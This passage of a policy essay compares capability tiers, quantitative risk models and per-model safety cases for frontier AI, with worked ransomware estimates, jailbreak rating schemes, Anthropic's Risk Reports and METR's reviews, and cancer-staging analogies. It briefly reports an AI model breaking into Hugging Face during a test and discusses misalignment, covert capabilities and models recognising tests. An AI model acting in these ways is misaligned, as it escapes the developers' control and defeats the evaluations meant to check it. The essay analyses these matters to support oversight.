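3. They use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and those safeguards become its requirements.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds without deriving them mechanically. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, but would give them a larger role if the estimates become more reliable.

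Even so, the proposal would give outsiders a way to challenge a tier they think is too wide. Current frameworks provide no agreed standard for doing so. With a risk limit and a published risk model, an outsider could estimate how far a stronger model exceeds the limit under the tier's existing safeguards. Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to convince itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable, and avoids locking in particular safeguards too early.

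Someone has to choose the limit, however, and the choice is partly moral. It involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and deciding how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make that choice.

### From a scenario to an estimate

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, set out a way to build the necessary risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). It has six steps:

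1. Define a scenario, including who attacks whom and how.
2. Break the scenario into quantities that someone can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how a model with given scores would change each quantity.
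6. Combine the quantities into an overall result, such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum.

The third step matters because only the harm a model adds is attributable to it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises comparing a model with an appropriate base case before calling an increase in risk "minimal" or "substantial".

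A companion paper from SaferAI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. The researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. Human experts, and language models used in place of experts, estimated how benchmark scores relate to these quantities.

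SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each quantity from its range of plausible values, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how likely each level of harm is.

### Two models in one tier

A hypothetical example shows what such an estimate adds to a label. Models A and B have both crossed a developer's cyber threshold. The scenario is a ransomware attack, in which criminals break into a company's network, spread through it and encrypt its files to demand payment. The figures in the table already account for each model's safeguards.

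| Quantity | No AI help | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Damage per year, at $2 million an attack | $40 million | $60 million | $180 million |
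| Extra damage due to the model | none | $20 million | $140 million |

Model B's figure is less than double Model A's at every stage, but the advantages multiply across stages. Once the damage that would have happened anyway is subtracted, Model B adds seven times as much harm as Model A.

These are central estimates, and real estimators would be much less sure. Suppose they are 90% confident that the number of extra attacks is within a factor of four of their figure, and that the damage per attack is within a factor of three. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they combine by the square root of the sum of squares:

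√((ln 4)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

So the extra damage is 90% likely to be within a factor of 5.9 of the central estimate. That range is about $3 million to $120 million a year for Model A and about $24 million to $820 million a year for Model B.

The ranking of the two models by danger is fairly secure, even though their ranges overlap a good deal. The damage per attack is the same for both models, so an error in it raises or lowers both estimates together. If the errors in the numbers of extra attacks are independent, Model B has about a 95% chance of adding more harm. That chance would be higher if the estimators had erred in the same direction for both models, as they might if they misjudged how well companies defend themselves.

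A regulator can also check the estimate against a risk threshold. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 5% chance that a model adds more than $200 million of damage in a year. Model A, at 1.6%, is within the limit and Model B, at 37%, exceeds it, even though both have the same tier label.

With the indirect approach, the regulator would turn this limit into a capability threshold. The limit implies a central estimate of no more than $34 million ($200 million divided by 5.9), or 17 extra attacks a year. If everything else stayed at Model A's values, a model would lead to 17 extra attacks a year if it raised the chance of spreading through a network from 25% to 37%. Analysts could then look for a test result that corresponds to that level of help. The new threshold would fall between the two models.

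A developer could also use the table, but not a tier label, to compare and choose safeguards. Limiting Model B's attempts to Model A's 1,000 a year would reduce its extra damage from $140 million to $80 million. Blocking some of Model B's help with spreading through networks, so that it helps only as much as Model A, would reduce the extra damage to $68 million.

### Numbers that do not measure harm

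Some scores that look like continuous risk estimates measure something else. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a recent example, a Frontier Model Forum draft for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. The draft has four ratings, from zero to three. The forum invited comments on it until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

| Rating | Zero | Three |
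|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs skilled people to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

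The ratings contribute to scores for severity and likelihood, which the forum adds to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and sets a minimum and maximum for the rest. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so the same jailbreak could score differently in 2026 and 2028 because the baseline changes.

An earlier draft that Anthropic proposed in July works similarly. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic also adds four scores but treats the total as a minimum, so assessors can raise a jailbreak's category if the scores seem to understate the danger.

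Totals like these are ordinal, so a higher total is supposed to be worse, but a total of eight isn't twice as bad as four. Four ratings from zero to three have 256 combinations, and 44 of them add up to six. The forum's floor and ceiling would separate some of these, but jailbreaks with the same total could still differ widely in expected harm.

The step from a skilled user to a novice doesn't multiply risk by a fixed amount. Adding points would be sound if every point did, for instance by meaning ten times as much harm or ten times as many attackers, because adding points would then be the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The ratings are useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but they can't be used to estimate how much damage a model will do, and they apply to jailbreaks rather than to the model itself.

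OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on perplexity has the opposite problem. Perplexity is a truly continuous measure, but it measures ability. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p* over all tokens)

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Raising that chance to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4, which is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He therefore sees progress on prediction as the key to following advances in AI.

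Mint's *Explained* quotes the limits he has in mind. Developers would commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The proposal would thus apply a few cut-offs to a continuous scale, as capability tiers do.

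Mint lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Developers use different test data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger jumps in intelligence. The reasoning that models write before answering greatly increases their abilities without reducing their perplexity.

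That last weakness is the most serious for differences in risk within a tier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the proposed metric as essentially the loss from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Nothing the developer does afterwards changes the score. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further, so the two should have the same score, although GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer cyber requests.

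Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right metric for pacing AI development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity may therefore help decide when a whole generation of models needs closer scrutiny, but it can't replace an estimate of harm from a particular model with particular safeguards and users.

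### Precision and guesswork

Critics of risk estimates worry that a figure such as $140 million looks more reliable than it is. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions or are very uncertain. Such an estimate may give only a very broad range, with no clear place to set a threshold.

A developer can answer part of this by publishing the range. In the ransomware example, a range that spanned more than a factor of thirty still supported a fairly confident ranking of the two models. But if the estimate of extra attacks could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, instead of a factor of four, the chance that Model B is the more dangerous model would fall from 95% to 69%. The estimate would then add little to the tier label, and a developer might do better to work on better tests.

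Capability thresholds also depend on uncertain judgments about risk. A company that requires a certain level of security for a certain level of hacking ability is judging that the remaining risk would be tolerable. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. An explicit risk estimate is just as fallible, but other people can see its assumptions and challenge them.

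Much of the SaferAI method depends on expert judgement, and experts with the same background may make the same mistakes, which averaging their answers would not remove. SaferAI argues that published figures still help experts find where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a model is "high risk" may not know why, but if one thinks the model raises the chance of spreading through a network to 50% and the other says 30%, they can design a test to settle it.

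Self-interest is a harder problem than honest error. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A detailed model has many inputs that a company could lower. Four of Model B's inputs are higher than they would be without AI: the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chances of success at the first two stages. If the developer lowered each by 10%, no single change would look suspicious, but together they would cut the estimated extra damage from $140 million to $78 million.

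Independent estimators with access to the evidence would reduce this problem, as would a rule requiring the developer to publish every input. Qualitative claims are no safer from self-interest, because they give outsiders less to check. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises reports that quantify risk across its deployed models, but its August 2026 report called severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Readers could reasonably take that to mean anything from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

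### Deciding with a continuous number

A release decision is usually yes or no, so a continuous estimate still needs a cut-off when the developer decides. A defender of tiers could fairly ask what the extra work has achieved. One answer is that the safeguards don't have to jump at the cut-off. A developer can set a limit on residual harm and require each model's safeguards to be strong enough to meet it:

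share of harm to prevent = 1 − (limit ÷ inherent harm)

In the earlier example of a single safeguard across a wide tier, the limit was 50 units a year, and the model just below the threshold needed no safeguards. Under the formula, that model's developer would have to prevent 94.7% of its harm, almost as much as the 95% required at the threshold. A model with 50 units of inherent harm or less would need no safeguards. A small difference in inherent harm always produces a small difference in the share the developer has to prevent, so the edge effect disappears.

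Real safeguards can't always be adjusted as finely as the formula requires. A developer can tune a filter by degrees, but customer identity checks are either in place or not, and a new security system takes months to build. An error in the estimate would also make the requirement wrong. If the true inherent harm were five times the estimate, the residual harm would be five times the limit. A developer would need a safety margin, as it does with tiers, and Raman and colleagues recommend one large enough to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards.

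### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm is an average, so two models with the same expected harm can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a disaster. A model that causes $10 million of damage every year has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion. Most governments would worry more about the second, because a society can absorb small losses more easily than a single enormous one.

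A risk threshold can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each of several levels of harm. Koessler and colleagues find that other industries do this much more often than they set a single limit, which specifies one likelihood for one level of harm. A regulator might allow a 10% yearly chance of at least $100 million in damage, a 1% chance of at least $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of at least $10 billion. The model with steady losses would meet all three limits, but the other model would exceed the third by a factor of ten.

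Setting such a limit is much easier than finding out whether a model meets it. Ten years will pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time if the yearly chance of one is one in a thousand, and 90% of the time if it is one in a hundred. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help an analyst tell the two risks apart, and developers replace their models within months.

An estimate also omits any scenario that nobody thought to include. If OpenAI had calculated the cyber risk of its unreleased models in early 2026 solely from misuse by customers, the estimate would have omitted the risk of a model breaking into Hugging Face during a test. AI models have so many uses that no list of scenarios is likely to be complete. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend qualitative assessment alongside the numbers. They also count gradual harms, such as discrimination and damage to social norms,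 among the risks that could become intolerable, and these are hard to express as the probability of a single event.

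## The case for judging each model separately

A written argument can include evidence that nobody can reliably quantify, such as how a developer trained a model or why it trusts a particular test. A developer can therefore start an inquiry when a model reaches a capability threshold, then settle it with a written argument about that model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use parts of this approach. Anthropic has gone furthest, rebuilding its policy around such arguments in February 2026.

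### From a threshold to an argument

The usual way to assess a model individually is with a safety case, which Google DeepMind requires when a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels. The developer states a claim, for example that misuse of the model will not cause severe harm in the next six months. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the conditions under which the argument would fail. Decision-makers can then accept the argument, reject it, or ask for more evidence.

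Two hypothetical models past the same cyber threshold could need quite different arguments.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Why severe harm is unlikely | It cannot complete a long attack | Only 40 vetted security teams can use it |
| Main evidence | Tests with strong elicitation | Background checks and records of use |
| What would overturn the argument | A new version that completes long attacks | A team that loses control of its access |

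A tier would set the same minimum for both models. With separate arguments, each developer works on the weak point in its case, so Model A needs new tests after every round of training and Model B needs strong account security. Retesting Model B would add little, because its developer already assumes the worst about its abilities. The threshold is still useful because it lets developers skip the full case for a model that is clearly too weak to do severe harm.

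### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In its post on the February rewrite, Anthropic credits its old if-then rules with pushing it to build better safeguards, particularly the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, and often it could not tell from the tests whether a model that was clearly close had done so.

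Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

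The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. When it was unclear whether a model had crossed one, the company added the safeguards as a precaution, but its own doubts weakened its case for others to act. Meanwhile, government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that it came to think some of the safeguards needed at ASL-4 and above might be impossible without collective action. RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had left these higher levels largely undefined. It says it could have defined them to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

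The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also produces a Risk Report that covers how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and gives an overall level of risk. The report must also address any gap between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry.

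Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under these rules. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's system card, the rules focus less on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report. In April, Anthropic also published a separate argument about misalignment for Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model's training and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets.

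Ambiguous test results are a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone. They are a weaker reason to trust a written argument, which depends on the same results. But a written argument can also draw on evidence about safeguards. A developer that can't tell how much a model helps with weapons can still show that its safeguards would be adequate either way.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims.

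| Claim | Subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities | Models are unlikely to have them |
| 2 | Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Expected harm is low |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
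| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7 | The threat modelling itself | Sufficient |
| 8 | Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

Some of the claims back each other up. If Claim 3 is wrong and a model is severely misaligned, Claim 6 still offers some protection, though Anthropic expresses less confidence in Claim 6. No other claim backs up Claim 7. If Anthropic has overlooked a route to catastrophe, the conclusion could be false even if all the claims about the routes it considered are true.

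Claim 3 is Anthropic's conclusion that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four considerations, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. Its review of the training that these particular models received also supports "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment, which examines the finished models, supports "unlikely".

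That step is sound only if the considerations are fairly independent. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4. If each of the other three halves the odds, they fall to 1 to 32, a chance of about 3%. But if the other three would all miss the same kind of misalignment, together they halve the odds only once, and the chance is about 11%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the four considerations.

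The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was not slowing its development broadly, but it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, counts two of four ratings as having worsened, with neither above "low". The second was for known chemical and biological weapons. The blogger lists automated research as unchanged at "low", with less conviction than before, although METR's review of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low".

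A capability tier could not have recorded the change in the misalignment rating, because the incidents Anthropic cited did not make its models more capable. They gave the company reason to think it had underestimated the risk from existing capabilities.

### Different ratings on the same side of a threshold

Anthropic also rates individual models when it releases them. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's overall alignment risk "very low", largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties, and the covert capabilities that testers observed did not reduce Anthropic's confidence. Anthropic rated the risk from the next version, Opus 5.5, as "low". Anthropic had placed neither model past its AI research threshold, so their tier alone would not have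 shown this difference in assessed risk.

Models with the same risk label can still differ in assessed risk. hugobowne's *Overview* reports that Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's misalignment risk "very low", but higher than that of any earlier model.

The two Opus ratings don't prove that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model. Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in August, so part of the difference may reflect what the company had learned about all of its models. Measuring how much the two models differ would require rating both again on the same evidence. Rating one model by comparing it with another also passes on mistakes. If Anthropic was too optimistic about Fable 5, it was probably too optimistic about Opus 5.

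OpenAI moved in the same direction in 2026. It already reviewed each model's safeguards and capabilities before release, and its November guide extends that review to every stage from research to public release. An argument that the protections are sufficient at a given stage is in effect a safety case for that stage. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a judgment of this kind, since OpenAI's framework had no higher tier for the model.

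### A threshold that no model had met

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold, one day after publishing a system card that placed its newest released model below that threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the card and the documents Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before going public.

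| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
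| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The card and the second amendment can both be right, because the policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to the card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that.

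The other route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress across models at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

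Only a company can meet the second test, whereas a model can meet the first. If Anthropic assigned tiers by the second test, all its models, from the cheapest to the strongest, would move up on the same day, even though none of them had changed. The same models at a firm that did little research with them would stay in their current tier. Tiers assigned this way would therefore not show how Anthropic's models differ from one another.

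The company-wide test still makes sense when the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, because that risk depends on how a company uses all of its models together. Many of the suitable safeguards also apply to the whole company. Anthropic's plans, for example, include fuller records of critical development work and more ambitious security research. But the company also needs to judge separately what each model could do if an attacker used it or if it were misaligned.

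The evidence put the acceleration close to the threshold of a factor of two. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration below that threshold. Zinner notes that METR, which had the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

In a longer investigation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is two or more. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in the policy, and even a small difference in method could change whether Anthropic is judged to have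 crossed the policy's threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the report and the policy as showing that it already had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the capability threshold, which it describes as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If METR is right about the risk, it was possible to judge the danger at that time fairly clearly without knowing whether the models had crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence so far for treating a threshold as the start of an inquiry into a model's risk.

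### Discretion in place of commitment

The main objection to judging each model separately is that a company that writes the argument, rates the risk and decides what follows can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. An if-then rule at least sets the consequence in advance. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Its roadmap goals are not binding, and it recommends stricter measures for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

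The reliability of a rating also depends on the argument for it. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but METR (2026) found the argument for this rating inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

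METR also found that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

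The February report also left out a weakness Anthropic had not yet discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, about 50,000 contractors used the affected platforms, and the February report did not include those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but it concluded that other, unknown problems were more likely than it had thought.

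This failure counts against every approach in which a developer relies on its safeguards. Under a strict tier system, Anthropic would still have believed the required classifiers were in place. But a tier requires a particular safeguard, and an auditor can check whether it is running. With a written argument, a developer can conclude that the risk is low without anyone having checked every fact the argument depends on.

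In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those disclosed, but was surprised that the company published them. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal documents, had it assess the report's honesty, and published the assessment. According to the assessment, as iXBT describes it, the report was mostly candid, but one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A model trained by the company is hardly an independent reviewer, but publishing its assessment let readers know about the omission.

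Anthropic answers the objection in its reasons for the rewrite, saying that a commitment is of little use if the company cannot tell when it applies or cannot carry it out alone. It also hopes that publicly graded goals will still push its staff to improve safeguards. Fixed rules in a voluntary policy leave room for discretion too, because the company can rewrite them. But a change to a rule is visible, whereas a company could accept a weaker argument than it did last time without changing its policy.

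### What outside reviewers can check

Independent review is the main safeguard against self-serving arguments. Anthropic's policy requires it for Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest, and see the report with few or no redactions. In February, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require such a review, but that it was running pilots.

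METR has carried out several reviews, on terms that differed considerably.

| Subject | What METR used | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions |
| Misalignment, August report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
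| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but has little way to check whether the claims are true. In February, a review of that kind would have missed the problem with the contractor conversations, because the document did not mention it.

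Greater access solves that problem, but the evidence it provides may be withheld from readers. For METR's wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators conducted about 15 interviews and saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, training data on computing power and efficiency, and the company's own forecasts. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Zinner notes that the withheld material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November determination.

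Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

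His argument is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a government inspector could see it without publishing it. Evaluators currently depend on the companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that this falls far short of bank examiners' independence. A company that dislikes a review could offer less access next time, which gives a reviewer who wants to return some reason to be gentle.

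METR seems to have resisted that pressure so far, since it criticised the February report and disputed the August figures in public. But it could not require Anthropic to change a rating or delay a model. OpenAI also makes the final decision internally, with a committee of its own board overseeing the leadership's choices.

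## How staging in medicine and engineering handles variation

Doctors and engineers sorted cases into levels long before AI developers did, and they can compare their levels with what later happened to patients or equipment. Oncologists use a few coarse stages, which they have split several times. Kidney specialists use a continuous risk equation alongside their stages. Engineers give each safety system a level and also calculate its probability of failure. Security teams combine a severity score for each software flaw with an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it.

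### How a cancer gets its stage

For most solid cancers, doctors record the size or depth of the tumour (T), whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes (N), and whether it has spread to distant organs (metastasis, M). The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) publishes rules for assigning each combination a stage from I to IV. *Incorporation of clinical and biological factors improves prognostication* dates the system to 1959.

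In colon cancer, a T4 tumour has broken through the outer surface of the bowel or grown into a neighbouring organ. If it has reached no lymph nodes, the cancer is stage II. Affected nodes make it stage III, even if the tumour is small, and distant spread makes it stage IV. *Poor survival in stage IIB/C (T4N0) compared to stage IIIA* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes how the AJCC refined these stages. The fifth edition of its staging system had four stages, the sixth split stage II in 2002, and by 2010 stages II and III had three parts each.

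*Construction of a new clinical staging system for colorectal cancer* gives five-year survival for patients in a US cancer registry.

| Stage | Patients | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| I | 6,105 | 75.6% |
| IIA | 7,900 | 59.8% |
| IIB | 249 | 42.1% |
| IIC | 167 | 33.2% |
| IIIA | 1,026 | 72.0% |
| IIIB | 5,876 | 48.8% |
| IIIC | 678 | 26.5% |
| IV | 4,694 | 11.3% |

About half of stage III patients survive for five years, but the five-year survival rate is nearly three times as high in stage IIIA as in stage IIIC. These rates may not hold for other patients, because the sample appears to consist of patients whose surgeons examined too few lymph nodes.

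The variance calculation used earlier for AI models gives a more favourable result for coarse stages when applied to this table. Differences between the four main stages account for about 92% of the variance in survival among the eight groups, and the other 8% lies within stages II and III. The share within stages is small because most patients are near the average for their stage, with 95% of stage II patients in IIA and 78% of stage III patients in IIIB. The main stage is a poor guide to survival for the minority in the other substages. The calculation also leaves out differences between patients in the same row, which the table doesn't show.

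The worst cases in one cancer stage can be about as bad as cases in the next. *Current treatment and surveillance modalities are not sufficient* looked at stage III patients with a T4 tumour and at least seven affected lymph nodes. Their five-year survival was 23.5%, compared with 20.9% for patients in M1a, a subgroup of stage IV. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### When a lower stage has worse survival

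The table also shows that patients in stage IIIA live longer than patients in IIB or IIC, so the stages are in the wrong order. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in 34,999 patients with colon cancer. Five-year survival was 73.5% in stage IIIA and 51.1% in stages IIB and IIC combined. Deaths from other causes don't explain the difference. When *Re-Evaluation of the Survival Paradox* counted only deaths from colon cancer, five-year survival was 91.9% in IIIA, 74.2% in IIB and 72.5% in IIC.

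Treatment explains some of the difference in survival between stage IIIA and stages IIB and IIC. About 70% of stage IIIA patients had chemotherapy after surgery, compared with 41% of those in IIB and IIC. Within IIIA, 84.1% of patients who had chemotherapy survived for five years, compared with 49.5% of those who did not. Much of this survival gap may exist because doctors are less likely to give chemotherapy to frail patients. Some patients classified as stage II may also belong in stage III, because a surgeon who removes only a few lymph nodes can miss the affected ones.

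Chu and colleagues matched patients on age, other illnesses and similar factors, then adjusted for chemotherapy and the number of nodes examined. Before this adjustment, patients in IIB and IIC died at 1.76 times the rate of patients in IIIA. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.51. They suggest that T4 tumours may be inherently more aggressive, even without affected nodes.

Both explanations have counterparts in AI. Survival after treatment resembles residual risk, because it reflects both the disease and its treatment. A model in a higher tier can therefore cause less harm than one in a lower tier if its developer protects it much better, as OpenAI may have done with Astra. But a higher tier can also contain models that are less dangerous even before safeguards are applied. The AJCC's rules give affected lymph nodes priority over tumour depth, and an AI framework could make a similar mistake by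 giving too much weight to one ability.

### Criteria for a good set of stages

Groome, Schulze and colleagues (2001), in *A comparison of published head and neck stage groupings*, proposed four criteria for judging how well a set of stages groups patients:

- **Hazard consistency:** the different T, N and M combinations within a stage have similar survival.
- **Hazard discrimination:** survival differs between stages.
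- **Outcome prediction:** the stages predict well which patients will be cured.
- **Balance:** the stages divide patients fairly evenly.

Groome and colleagues tested eight schemes for grouping cancers of the mouth, using records of 556 patients diagnosed in southern Norway between 1983 and 1995. Each scheme received a score from 0 (best) to 7 (worst). The official scheme, from the AJCC and its international counterpart, came last with 6.50, and the best scored 1.66. Groome and colleagues point out that the official scheme was the only one designed without empirical investigation.

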